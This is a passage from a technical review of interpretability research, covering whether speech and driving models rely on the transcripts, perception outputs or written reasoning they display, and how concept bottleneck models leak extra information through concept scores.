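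Arora and colleagues gave transcripts from a stronger recognizer to the network with the link, without retraining it, and its score rose to 81.0. On SLUE, another dataset with less training data, the score rose from 60.3 to 70.1. The labels therefore depend partly on the transcript. In one command, "change the bedroom lights to green", the network transcribed "the bedroom lights" as "the color of lights", but still labeled the command as mentioning a place in the house, although the transcript contains no such place.

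### Tests and systems from 2026

Many speech language models now answer without writing a transcript, but some may still form one internally. Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, describes when this would matter. Let $A$ be the audio, $T$ its transcript and $Y$ the correct answer. The useful information that only the audio provides is

$$\Delta I_Y = I(A; Y) - I(T; Y)$$

A system answering a factual question loses little by relying on the words, because the audio adds almost no other useful information. The audio can add a lot when the task is to recognize emotion or sarcasm.

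Billa compared each speech model with a cascade that used the same underlying language model, so that differences in reasoning wouldn't be mistaken for differences in speech processing. Billa measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 at chance level and 1 when two systems always agree. On sorting news stories by topic, the speech model Ultravox and its matching cascade had a kappa of 0.93. When both were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time. Qwen2-Audio agreed less with its cascade, with a kappa between 0.54 and 0.85 on tasks that can be solved from the words alone.

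Shared mistakes alone don't prove that Ultravox works from an internal transcript. In 81% of the shared errors on news topics, the transcription was correct, so the same language model may have misjudged the same content regardless of how it arrived. Billa gives more direct evidence by decoding transcript words from the models' hidden layers and by erasing text information from those layers. The erasure results indicate that the models' answers depend on this information.

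Access to the audio didn't give the speech models an advantage in recognizing emotion, where it should have mattered most. On television dialogue, the best cascade was right 51.8% of the time, and the three open-weight speech models were right between 30.2% and 43.6% of the time. The speech models were also less robust to noise. Gemini 2.0 Flash beat the best cascade by 2.0 points at judging sentiment in clean recordings, but trailed it by 5.6 points when background voices were as loud as the speaker.

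Other tests use speech in which the words and the voice point to different answers. *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (2026) describes VoxParadox, a set of 2,000 such examples, on which models often choose the answer the words imply over the one the voice indicates. The survey also reports that cascades outperformed end-to-end models at following instructions that involve tone and manner of speaking.

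*Kraken*, Sony's speech-to-speech translator, writes intermediate text, but the original speech also bypasses that text to reach both the language model and the component that generates the final audio. Withholding the speech from the audio generator lowered the similarity between the original and translated voices from 0.75 to 0.65. Withholding it from the language model lowered voice similarity only to 0.73, but reduced a score for matching prosody from 2.48 to 2.38.

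These results show that Kraken uses the audio to reproduce how someone speaks, but not that it uses the audio to choose the translated words, which is what ContraProst measures. A translation can imitate the speaker's emphasis even if its wording misses what the emphasis meant. Kraken's designers did not test whether the wording follows the transcript when the transcript and the audio disagree.

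## Do driving systems plan from the objects and maps they display?

A driving network can display what it detects, such as nearby cars, pedestrians and lane lines, but its planned path doesn't necessarily depend on that display. In UniAD, a network from 2023, the planner receives features from the modules that produce the display. In PARA-Drive, from 2024, engineers can switch off the display modules without changing the path. Adding training losses for object detection can still make a network drive better, but some recent planners do well with fewer such losses or none. Some newer driving models explain their plans in words, and in two recent tests changing the explanation hardly changed the path.

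### From cameras to a path

A jointly trained driving network usually has three parts:

- An encoder combines the images from several cameras into a bird's-eye grid, in which each cell holds a vector of features for one patch of ground.
- Heads turn the grid into outputs that people can read. These can include boxes around road users, a map of lanes and road edges, forecasts of where each road user will go, and an occupancy map of the ground that will be occupied over the next few seconds.
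- A planner outputs the car's own path for the next few seconds as a list of points.

The main loss compares the planned path with the path an expert driver took. The auxiliary losses compare the heads' outputs with labeled objects and maps.

In UniAD, which Hu, Yang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving*, the modules pass features to one another. Each detected object has a query, a vector that gathers information about the object from the grid. Another query represents the car itself and goes through the tracking and motion modules, where it picks up information from the queries for other road users and lanes. The planner combines the car's query with a command, such as "turn left", gathers more information from the grid and outputs a path $\hat{\tau}$.

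When the network is in use, a last step moves the path away from occupied ground by minimizing

$$\lambda_{\text{coord}} \, \|\tau - \hat{\tau}\|^2 + \lambda_{\text{obs}} \sum_t D(\tau_t, \hat{O}^t)$$

The first term keeps the final path $\tau$ close to the original one. The penalty $D$ is large when the point for time $t$ lies near an occupied cell in the occupancy map $\hat{O}^t$. An engineer could therefore change the path by editing the occupancy map. The displayed boxes affect the path less directly, because the planner receives hidden vectors rather than the boxes and can also get information from the grid without going through the other modules. Hu and colleagues show that the path can remain reasonable even when the tracker misses an object.

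"Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving" reports that linking the modules lowered the collision rate to 0.43%, compared with 0.94% with separate heads and 0.77% for a planner trained without the other modules.

### A planner that doesn't need the display

In *PARA-Drive* (2024), Weng, Ivanovic and colleagues removed the links between UniAD's modules one by one and found that the planner still worked without them. Removing the link from mapping to motion forecasting, along with the final occupancy adjustment, lowered the collision rate from 0.40% to 0.13% and the average distance between the planned path and the human driver's from 0.83 meters to 0.53. The occupancy adjustment had often produced zigzag paths near groups of objects.

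Hu and colleagues had found that the same adjustment reduced collisions. Part of the disagreement probably comes from how they measured collisions. Their method used a coarse grid and ignored which way the car was facing, so it counted collisions in about 0.4% of cases even for the human drivers' recorded paths. Weng and colleagues corrected both problems.

PARA-Drive has no links between the planner and the other heads. With $x$ for the camera images, $B$ for the grid, $o$ for the displayed objects and maps, and $e$ for the command and any data on the car's own motion,

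$$B = E(x), \qquad o = H(B), \qquad \tau = P(B, e)$$

The path $\tau$ doesn't depend on $o$, so the display comes from a side head. Deleting a pedestrian from the display wouldn't change the path, and the planner might avoid a pedestrian that the detection head missed. With the other heads switched off, PARA-Drive runs 2.77 times as fast as UniAD, and engineers can turn those heads back on for display or safety checks.

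The heads still matter during training. Weng and colleagues trained versions without one of the heads, each with a planner that received only the grid and a command. The last column of the table gives the share of planned points outside the human driver's lane.

| Heads in training | Collisions (%) | Distance from human path (m) | Outside lane (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mapping, occupancy and motion | 0.20 | 0.57 | 1.20 |
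| No mapping | 0.16 | 0.53 | 3.03 |
| No occupancy | 0.64 | 0.82 | 4.43 |
| No motion | 0.60 | 0.86 | 4.49 |

Collisions tripled without the occupancy or motion head. Without the mapping head, the two usual measures improved slightly, but the planned path left the lane more than twice as often.

Weng and colleagues also tested planners that received information from one module instead of the grid. They compared passing on the module's readable output with passing on its hidden features. The table gives collision rates in percent.

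| Module | Readable output | Hidden features |
|---|---|---|
| Motion | 0.97 | 0.14 |
| Mapping | 1.22 | 0.20 |
| Occupancy | 1.85 | 0.38 |

A planner that received only the boxes collided about seven times as often as one that received the motion module's hidden features. Those features evidently contain useful information that the boxes lack, just as a transcript decoder's hidden states in speech translation contain useful information that the transcript lacks. Restricting the planner to the displayed outputs would therefore make it much less accurate, although a planner that received all three readable outputs together might do better than one that received only the boxes.

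### From recorded drives to simulated ones

These tests are open-loop: they compare a plan with a recorded drive, and the plan never affects what happens next. A network can do well on them without perceiving its surroundings. AD-MLP, which uses no cameras and extrapolates from the car's speed and past movement, had an average error of 0.56 meters, the same as PARA-Drive. Most recorded driving is straight ahead, but on turns and lane changes, AD-MLP's collision rate was 0.94%, compared with 0.14% for PARA-Drive.

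In a closed-loop test, a simulator carries out the network's plan, and the network must then plan from the resulting situation. Holtz, Hanselmann and colleagues (2026) used such tests in *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* to develop BevAD, a network based on PARA-Drive. They kept object detection but dropped the mapping, motion and occupancy heads, which took a lot of computation and brought no demonstrable closed-loop improvement in initial tests. These initial tests are weaker evidence than a full set of comparisons, but they are closer to real driving than Weng and colleagues' open-loop tests.

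The detection loss was still important. In most of their experiments, Holtz and colleagues trained the encoder on detection, then froze it, so the planning loss didn't affect the grid.

They then changed how much of the grid the planner received. They hid the cells on the far left and right, and merged each square patch of the remaining cells into a single vector, or token. The success rate is the share of 220 short simulated routes that the car completed successfully.

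| Planner's view of the grid | Tokens | Success (%) | Open-loop error (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full grid | 10,000 | 36.4 | 1.45 |
| Sides hidden only during testing | 6,000 | 41.4 | 1.45 |
| Sides hidden | 6,000 | 42.0 | 1.53 |
| Sides hidden, 2 × 2 patches | 1,500 | 48.2 | 1.43 |
| Sides hidden, 4 × 4 patches | 375 | 57.4 | 1.43 |
| Sides hidden, 5 × 5 patches | 240 | 40.9 | 1.73 |

Compression raised the success rate from 36% to 57%, while the open-loop error hardly changed. Training the encoder to produce a coarse grid from the start reached only 40%. The planner does better with a summary of the features, even though the encoder needs fine detail to build them well.

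With the full grid, the planner's attention was often concentrated on distant cells that were irrelevant or hidden from view. In one example, its attention was strongly focused on a traffic light, but the car ran the red light. In another, almost none of its attention was on oncoming traffic. Holtz and colleagues suspect that the planner had memorized landmarks from the training routes. Such memorization is a form of causal confusion, in which a network associates an action with something that merely accompanies the action's cause.

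Hiding the sides of the grid from an already trained planner improved its driving (second row of the table), so those cells must have been affecting its plans, mostly for the worse. This is better evidence than attention weights, which don't prove that a cell affected the plan. An accurate object display would not have revealed the problem, because the detection head can mark an oncoming car correctly whether or not the planner responds to it.

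### Pretrained vision in place of perception labels

An encoder can learn about the scene from labeled objects and maps, but it can learn much of the same from a large vision model trained on other images. In *Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026) compared the two. They added a loss that makes a planner's features resemble those of a frozen vision model. This is also an auxiliary loss, but it produces nothing a person can read.

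In one study, researchers trained a planner called TransFuser using five vision models as targets, with and without perception losses for detecting road users and labeling the bird's-eye view. The scores are out of 100 and combine collisions, staying on the road, progress and other criteria.

| Training | No vision model | Worst of five | Best of five | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With perception losses | 83.6 | 88.8 | 89.3 | 0.5 |
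| Without perception losses | 82.6 | 86.4 | 89.1 | 2.7 |

Perception losses added 2.4 points to the worst result but only 0.2 to the best, which suggests that a well-chosen vision model already supplies most of what the labels provide. Imitating a randomly initialized model lowered TransFuser's score by 1.6 points, so the benefit of imitation comes from the vision model's training and not just from having another loss.

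The study's best planner, based on the DiffusionDrive design, scored 92.3 without perception losses. The same design scored between 91.3 and 91.9 with them, depending on the vision model. *GGDriver* (2026) also trains its planner without perception losses.

Other results support keeping perception in the network. In *UniTeD* (2026), combining perception and planning raised the driving score by 2.8 points over a version that kept them separate. This comparison measures the benefit of joint training but doesn't show whether a planner with a strong pretrained encoder needs perception labels.

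### What the heads are good for

A network's perception outputs can also improve the planner's training targets. Expert drivers drift within their lane for reasons that don't appear in the network's inputs, and copying them exactly can teach it false associations. In *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision*, Huang, Qu and colleagues (2025) replaced points on the expert's path with nearby points on the lane centerline that the network detected. They also penalized plans that overlapped the predicted positions of other road users. Their planner completed 48.6% of the simulated routes and did much better than the same architecture trained only to imitate experts.

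Heads also help with debugging. Suppose a car drives toward a pedestrian. If the detection head marks the pedestrian, the grid contained the necessary information and the fault is probably in the planner. If the head misses the pedestrian, the fault is more likely in the encoder, although the head itself may have failed.

A separate safety program can compare the planned path with the detected boxes and brake if they overlap. The boxes then affect the car's movement even if the planner never receives them. This check isn't fully independent of the planner, because the detection head and the planner share an encoder. If the encoder leaves an object out of the grid, both will probably miss it.

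These are good reasons to keep the heads, but their output is easy to mistake for an explanation of the plan. If a car brakes while its screen shows a pedestrian, an engineer may conclude that it braked for the pedestrian. The planner could instead have responded to another car's brake lights, or to a landmark where drivers in the training data usually slowed down. One test is to edit the pedestrian out of the camera images and see whether the car still brakes. In a parallel design, switching off the detection head can't answer the question because doing so never changes the plan.

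### Written reasoning and the path driven

Vision-language-action models take camera images as input, write a short explanation and output a path. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) describes the architecture of one such model, Nvidia's Alpamayo. A language model writes what the car should do and why, and a second component then generates the path. That component has access to the language model's internal vectors for the images, the car's past movement and the written text. The text can therefore influence the path, but the component can also use the other inputs without relying on the text.

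In *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025), Song, Huai and colleagues tested whether such text matters. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 50,000 driving scenes to write its reasoning and then a path. In one test, they replaced the decision in its reasoning with an incompatible one from another scene and let the model continue. They also trained versions that lacked some of the inputs or wrote no reasoning. The table gives closed-loop scores out of 100 for three seconds of driving.

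| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete model | 92.38 |
| Incompatible decision inserted | 92.17 |
| Images from a contradictory scene | 92.27 |
| Trained without reasoning | 92.60 |
| Trained without reasoning or images | 92.54 |
| Trained without speed, past movement or route | 79.19 |

If the path had followed the inserted decisions, the score should have fallen sharply. The model relied mostly on the car's speed, past movement and route. When Song and colleagues mirrored the sideways part of the past movement in another version of the model, the path contradicted the text in every sample they inspected. For example, the text might correctly give reasons for a left turn while the path went right.

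Speech translators, by contrast, rely heavily on the transcripts they write. Written reasoning probably matters less in driving because a car's recent movement already predicts most of its next three seconds. It might be more useful for longer or less predictable maneuvers.

*CausalDriveBench* (2026) found much the same in two newer models, Alpamayo 1.5 and OpenREAD. As long as a model had either the images or the car's past movement, it produced nearly identical paths in the same scene whether the inserted text called for emergency braking, a turn or hard acceleration. When the images were removed, the text had a small effect in OpenREAD and no measurable effect in Alpamayo 1.5.

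Engineers can also train a model so that its text and path agree. *WorkDrive* (2026) rewarded paths that matched the maneuver stated in the text, and the two then agreed in 100% of cases. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) instead checks for agreement while the model runs, which could catch a car that announces a left turn but plans a right one. But the text and path can also agree because the model derives both from the same images and past movement.

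## Can a prediction be forced to pass through human-understandable concepts?

A concept bottleneck model predicts named concepts, such as the color of a bird's wing, and then computes its answer from those predictions alone. A person can therefore correct a concept the model got wrong and get a new answer. The model loses accuracy when the answer depends on something outside its list of concepts, and most designs that recover this accuracy let information reach the answer without passing through the concepts. Language models that generate text have needed such a bypass, because no list of concepts covers everything that determines the next word.

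### An encoder and a predictor

Systems for recognizing faces and animals already worked through named attributes in 2009, but end-to-end networks soon overtook them in accuracy. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived the idea with a simple recipe. They took an ordinary image network, resized one hidden layer to have one unit per concept, and added a loss that trains each unit to predict its concept. The layers up to that point form the encoder $g$, which turns an image $x$ into concept scores $\hat{c} = g(x)$. The remaining layers form the predictor $f$, which turns the scores into a label. With $y$ for the correct label and $c_j$ for the correct value of concept $j$, the objective is

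$$L = L_y(f(g(x)), y) + \lambda \sum_j L_{c_j}(g_j(x), c_j)$$

This is the usual weighted sum of a main loss and auxiliary losses. The only difference from a model with a side head is that $f$'s sole input is $\hat{c}$.

In an invented example of a correction, a model has to decide whether a photograph shows a yellow-billed or a black-billed cuckoo. The bird is a yellow-billed cuckoo in the shade. The predictor multiplies each concept's probability by a weight, adds the results and subtracts 3. A positive total means "yellow-billed".

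| Concept | Predicted probability | Weight | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow bill | 0.1 | 4 | 1 |
| Reddish-brown wings | 0.8 | 2 | 0.8 |
| White belly | 0.95 | 0 | 0.95 |

The total is $0.4 + 1.6 + 0 - 3 = -1$, which gives the yellow-billed cuckoo a probability of 27%, so the model picks the wrong species. Someone who can see that the bill is yellow changes 0.1 to 1. The total becomes 2.6, the probability rises to 93% and the label changes. The dark pixels around the bill can't override the correction, because they can affect the label only through the value that was corrected.

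### Three ways to train the two parts

Koh and colleagues compared three training methods, which differ in what $f$ learns from.

| Training | What $f$ receives during training | Losses that train $g$ |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | the correct concept values | concept losses |
| Sequential | the scores of a finished $g$ | concept losses |
| Joint | the scores of $g$ while it is still learning | concept losses and label loss |

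After training, $f$ receives predicted concepts in all three cases. Independent training doesn't prepare $f$ for errors in those predictions. Sequential training lets $f$ adapt to them, and joint training also adjusts $g$'s scores to suit $f$.

One task was to identify 200 species of birds from 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as wing color and bill shape. The other was to grade arthritis in knee X-rays from 0 to 3, using ten concepts that radiologists also use, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. The table gives the share of birds and of bird attributes that each network got wrong, and its root-mean-square error on the knee grades.

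| Network | Wrong species (%) | Wrong attributes (%) | Knee grade error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 24.0 | 3.4 | 0.435 |
| Sequential bottleneck | 24.3 | 3.4 | 0.418 |
| Joint bottleneck | 19.9 | 3.1 | 0.418 |
| Trained without concepts | 17.5 | 9.3 (by a probe) | 0.441 |
| Concepts on a side head | 16.2 | – | 0.425 |

The bottleneck did not hurt performance on the knee data, where the sequential model needed only about a quarter of the data to match the network trained without concepts. On the bird data, it lowered accuracy by 2 to 7 percentage points. The side head gave the best bird accuracy, which suggests that concept labels help the shared layers and that the loss of accuracy comes from the restriction on $f$.

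Bottleneck models did better than a network trained without concepts when the background was misleading. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own type of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The network trained without concepts misidentified 62.7% of the birds, compared with 48% to 50% for the bottleneck models.

### How much corrections help

To simulate an expert's corrections, Koh and colleagues replaced predicted concepts with the correct values. Correcting two of the ten knee concepts lowered the grading error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. On birds, they corrected related attributes together, such as all the possible wing colors, and accuracy rose substantially only after they had corrected several groups.

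Corrections helped independently trained models most, because their predictors had learned from correct values. In a jointly trained knee model with a concept weight $\lambda$ of only 0.01, corrections slightly increased the error. The label loss had shifted the scores away from their intended meanings, so $f$ no longer used correct values as the experts would.

In the bird task, the sequential and joint predictors received unbounded scores instead of probabilities, none of which represents complete certainty. To correct a concept, Koh and colleagues therefore set its score to the 5th or 95th percentile of its training values. Passing probabilities to $f$ instead made corrections work better, but it raised the joint model's error without corrections from 19.9% to 22.4%.

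Koh and colleagues acknowledge that the bird results are optimistic. They gave every bird of a species the same attributes by majority vote, so the "corrections" describe the species rather than the individual bird. The results are also optimistic because real experts make mistakes when they correct attributes.

### When no concept names what matters

Suppose two equally common species agree on every listed concept and differ only in tail length, which the photograph shows but the list omits. Even with perfect concept predictions, $f$ can only guess between them. The concepts are then incomplete, which in the notation of information theory means that

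$$I(Y; X \mid C) = H(Y \mid C) - H(Y \mid X, C) > 0$$

Here $Y$ is the label, $X$ is the image, $C$ is the correct concept values, and the vertical bar means "given". $H(Y \mid C)$ is the uncertainty about the label that remains once the concepts are known, and $H(Y \mid X, C)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the image is known too. The difference is the information about the label that is in the image but not in the concepts. For the two species, this difference is $1 - 0 = 1$ bit. If it were zero, a strict bottleneck need not lose any information about the label.

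*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that real concept lists are usually incomplete, because annotation is expensive and nobody knows in advance every concept a task will need. In its experiments, accuracy fell when bird models were trained on fewer concepts, and it fell most with independent training. Joint training loses less accuracy because $g$ can encode information about the label in the exact values of its scores. Researchers disagree about whether this leakage is a defect.

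### Stricter and looser bottlenecks

The concept loss doesn't prevent leakage, because it requires each unit to predict its concept but doesn't limit what else the unit encodes (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025, *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*). Some designs tighten the bottleneck to reduce leakage, while others loosen it to regain accuracy.

| Design | What $f$ receives | Bypass? | Price |
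|---|---|---|---|
| Hard concepts | 0 or 1 for each concept | no | accuracy, if concepts are incomplete |
| Autoregressive hard concepts | 0 or 1 for each concept | no | the same, and slower prediction |
| Concept embeddings | a vector for each concept | yes, within the vectors | corrections replace only part of the information |
| Extra units or a residual path | concept scores and unlabeled features | yes | $f$ may rely on the unlabeled features |

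A model with hard concepts rounds each concept prediction before passing it to $f$, which removes hidden information but also the model's uncertainty. An autoregressive model predicts the concepts one at a time, using earlier ones as inputs, so it can learn that certain wing and tail colors occur together. Neither design can add a concept that is missing from the concept set.

A concept embedding model represents each concept with a mixture of two vectors, both computed from the image:

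$$\hat{c}_i = p_i \, c_i^{+}(x) + (1 - p_i) \, c_i^{-}(x)$$

A person can read the probability $p_i$ and set it to 0 or 1, which selects one of the vectors. But that vector can still contain information about the bird's tail, so information from the image can reach the label without passing through $p_i$.

Extra units and residual paths add an explicit bypass around the concepts, $f(\hat{c}, \psi(x))$, where $\psi(x)$ holds features without labels. The toy network $y = 0.1c + 0.9r$ had this kind of bypass and hardly used its accurate wings prediction. Koh and colleagues warn that correcting one concept is no longer a clean intervention, because the unlabeled features may contain the same concept.

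### A test with a known missing concept

Real photographs make it hard to tell whether a model fails because of its design or its concept list. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) therefore generated pictures of robots whose type depends on known body parts. A network trained without concepts classified 88% of the robots correctly. A standard bottleneck with the right concepts scored 84.5%, and 92.0% after its concept predictions were perfectly corrected.

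They then replaced the concept "foot shape" with the six foot types present in the training data, although the test data had ten. The standard bottleneck scored 77.6%, and correcting its concepts raised that only to 85.7%. None of the three looser designs beat the network without concepts either, even with every concept corrected. The embedding model came closest, at 87.6%.

The embeddings contained the missing information. A probe trained on robots with unfamiliar feet recovered their foot shape 99% of the time, but probes trained on familiar feet did so only 30% to 90% of the time. The predictor had also learned only from familiar feet, so it could make little use of the information about unfamiliar ones. A bypass might help more when the unnamed feature looks the same in training and in use.

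How much corrections help also depends on which concepts the helper gets wrong. Across both concept lists, a simulated expert who was 80% accurate on every concept gave the standard bottleneck 42% of the gain from perfect corrections. A language model with about the same overall accuracy gave it only 11%, because it could only guess whether a robot had knees, the concept that most often needed correcting. On the list of right concepts, the language model's corrections slightly lowered accuracy.

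A complete list of concepts can make a bottleneck far more useful than an ordinary network. Skirzyński and colleagues also trained models to check Sudoku boards, using 27 concepts, each indicating whether one row, column or block contains every digit once. The models could leave uncertain boards to a person but had to be 99% accurate on the rest. The standard bottleneck classified 79.8% of the boards without human help, compared with 2.6% for a network trained without concepts.

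### Concepts labeled by foundation models

Human concept labels are scarce, so many newer bottlenecks use labels from large pretrained models instead. Typically, a language model proposes the concepts and a vision-language model such as CLIP scores how well each one fits each image. In *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) compared such labels with human labels for the same list of concepts.

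The best labeling model had 97% precision and 90% recall on bird attributes. On celebrity faces, no model exceeded 69% precision or 67% recall, and on simple computer-generated shapes, none exceeded 32% precision.

Poor concepts often went unnoticed because the final answers were still good. One bottleneck trained on CLIP's scores predicted the gender of celebrities with an F1 of 0.99, compared with 0.95 for a bottleneck trained on human labels. But the CLIP-trained bottleneck scored only 0.41 for concept accuracy, compared with 0.75 for the one trained on human labels.

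Corrections can also make such models less accurate. When CLIP labeled the robot concepts, perfect corrections lowered the standard bottleneck's accuracy from 71.9% to 53.6%. Rounding the model's own concept predictions to 0 or 1 caused a similar drop, although it changed none of the yes-or-no answers. Skirzyński and colleagues conclude that the predictor had relied on leakage, which any correction removes.

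Another option is to pass words instead of scores. In *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026), a frozen multimodal model describes the image in several captions, and a separate classifier uses only the text. In *Chat-CBM* (2025), a language model chooses the label from concepts stated in words. According to the paper, this prevents leakage but limits the model when the concepts are incomplete.

### Concept bottlenecks in language models

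Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, built strict bottlenecks for text classification. On four datasets, accuracy stayed within 0.6 points of the same language model fine-tuned without concepts. Part of that accuracy came from a correction step that set a concept's training label to zero if the concept belonged to a different class than the text. A negative film review would be marked as lacking "great acting" even if it praised the actors. The step raised accuracy by 3.5 points on average, but it made the concept labels depend partly on the correct answer.

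For text generation, Sun and colleagues used topics or sentiments as concepts and added a layer of unlabeled units. To stop these units from duplicating the concepts, they trained a classifier to detect the concepts in them while training the units to make it fail. When they turned one topic up and the others down, 85% of the generated news texts matched the chosen topic with this adversarial training, compared with 52% without it.

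Sun and colleagues measured fluency by the perplexity that a separate language model, Llama-3-8B, assigned to the generated text. Compared with a model fine-tuned without concepts, perplexity rose from 6.6 to 13.0 on customer reviews and from 12.5 to 18.3 on news, but fell from 41.5 to 37.6 on encyclopedia text. They consider such differences minor because perplexity can reach about 500 when sentences lack fluency.

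Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) announced a general-purpose language model with concepts built in from the start of training. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe how it splits the last hidden state $h$ into three parts:

$$h = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon$$

The first part, $\hat{k}$, is a weighted sum of vectors for more than 33,000 named concepts. The second, $\hat{u}$, is a similar sum over a larger set of unnamed concepts that the model learns on its own, and $\varepsilon$ is the remainder. Because the output layer is linear, each part's contribution to a token's score can be calculated exactly.

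The three parts always add up to the original hidden state $h$ because the remainder $\varepsilon$ is defined as $h - \hat{k} - \hat{u}$. But information can still bypass the named concepts $\hat{k}$ and reach the output through the unnamed concepts $\hat{u}$ or through $\varepsilon$, so this isn't a strict bottleneck. Training discourages the bypass by randomly dropping parts of $\varepsilon$ and by sometimes replacing $\hat{k}$ with the version computed from the correct concept labels. However, the paper's measure of how much predictions depend on concepts counts named and unnamed concepts together, so a high value wouldn't show that the named concepts determine the text.

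Madsen and colleagues trained models with and without the concept module across a thousandfold range of computation. The module reduced performance slightly, and the reduction didn't grow with scale. Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average of similar-sized open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computation. That gap reflects both the module and the smaller amount of training, so the comparison across scales is better evidence of the module's effect.

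## How much extra information do supervised concepts carry, and does it matter?

A concept score can carry much more information than the concept it is named after, even if it always predicts that concept correctly. In one experiment, a network's scores for "is a four" and "is a five" helped distinguish odd digits from even ones in images that contained no fours or fives. When extra information leaks through the scores like this, the final answer depends on something the reader can't see, and correcting a concept can make the answer worse. Some researchers defend leakage as necessary for accuracy when the concept list is incomplete. Training on corrected concepts can keep corrections useful in models with leakage, but the concepts account for only part of these models' answers.

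### A hidden bit

Suppose a concept bottleneck model has to distinguish two equally common species, A and B, that both have black wings. For the concept "black wings", the encoder outputs 0.9 for every bird of species A and 0.7 for every bird of species B. Both scores round to "yes", so the concept prediction is always right. The true concept $C$ is the same for both species and gives no information about the species $Y$. The score $\hat{C}$ identifies the species exactly, because the predictor can answer A above 0.8 and B below it:

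$$I(Y; C) = 0, \qquad I(Y; \hat{C}) = H(Y) = 1 \text{ bit}$$

A reader would probably take a score of 0.7 to mean mild doubt that the wings are black. If the reader then confirms that they are by setting the score to 1, the model changes its answer from B, which is correct, to A.

Joint training rewards this code. With the usual logarithmic loss, lowering species B's score from 0.9 to 0.7 raises the average concept loss by about 0.13 but lets the label loss fall from $\ln 2$, about 0.69, to nearly zero. The total loss therefore falls unless the concept loss has a weight above about 5.5. Scores of 0.99 and 0.95 would distinguish the species just as well, and the concept loss would need a weight of about 34 to remove the incentive for that code.

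### Early evidence

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, looked for leakage in the knee and bird tasks of Koh and colleagues. They trained knee models with a single concept and compared them with a predictor that received the correct value of that concept. The table gives the error in the knee grade, with the range over the ten concepts in the middle column.

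| Model | One concept | All ten concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential training | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent training | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| Correct concept values | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

For every concept, the jointly trained model's score gave better results than the correct value, and using one concept worked almost as well as using all ten. The score must therefore have contained other information about the knee. The other two models' results were closer to those from the correct values because the label loss never trains their encoders.

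Margeloiu and colleagues also made saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel affects a prediction. Even with independent training, the maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird and the maps for "leg color" missed the leg. This evidence is weaker, and they suspected that existing saliency methods were poorly suited to the task. The labels may also partly explain the maps. All birds of a species have the same labels, so an encoder can predict leg color from any part of the bird that identifies the species.

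Leakage doesn't require joint training. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained an encoder to detect fours and fives in a set of handwritten digits that contained neither. They then froze the encoder and trained a second network to predict whether a digit was odd or even, using the encoder's two scores. A predictor given the correct concept values, which were always "no", could only have guessed, but the network given the scores reached 69% accuracy.

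A score reflects an image's distance from the boundary between "yes" and "no", and that distance varies with other features of the image. The "is a four" score had a correlation of −0.72 with the main direction in which the images varied. That direction alone predicted whether a digit was odd or even with 86% accuracy.

In another experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, the label was 1 if at least two of three independent concepts were true. They left one concept out of a jointly trained bottleneck, but the model still predicted the label with a score of 0.999, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A network given the correct values of the two remaining concepts scored only 0.875. Each of the bottleneck's two units predicted the missing concept with a score of about 0.75. Adding an unlabeled unit for the missing concept didn't reliably fix the leakage, because in some runs the unit held other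 information instead. Making the units uncorrelated didn't prevent leakage either, since uncorrelated variables can still share information.

### Why rounding is only a partial cure

A model can hide an extra bit in a concept score by outputting 0.9 or 0.7, and rounding both to 1 erases it. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on two artificial tasks whose concepts were irrelevant to the label. Accuracy was high with unrounded scores but fell to about 50% with rounding, as expected.

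However, rounding can leave information in a model's errors. If the encoder outputs 0.9 for species A and 0.4 for species B, the rounded predictions are "yes" and "no", which still identify the species. This code is easier to detect because the model is now wrong about species B's wings.

Using many concepts creates a different problem. Mahinpei and colleagues defined meaningless yes-or-no concepts by splitting the digit images at random, and found that even a modest number of them captured a surprising amount of information about the images. One such answer carries little information, but 20 answers have more than a million possible combinations. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) also warns that rounded concepts can leak information when they are irrelevant to the task. In such a model, every answer may be correct, but the predictor uses the answers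 together as a code for the image, so the concepts' names don't explain the label.

Rounding also discards legitimate uncertainty, such as a score of 0.7 for wings in a blurry photograph. The 2022 paper therefore combined rounding with Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network repeatedly with random units switched off to estimate the uncertainty in its predictions. This improved accuracy on tasks with ambiguous concepts without restoring the spurious accuracy on tasks with irrelevant concepts.

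### Three measures of leakage

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, define leakage as the information that the scores $\hat{c}$ add about the label once all the correct concept values $c$ are known:

$$I(y; \hat{c} \mid c) = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat{c}, c)$$

For the two black-winged species, this is $1 - 0 = 1$ bit. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) used the same formula to compare unrounded with rounded concepts.

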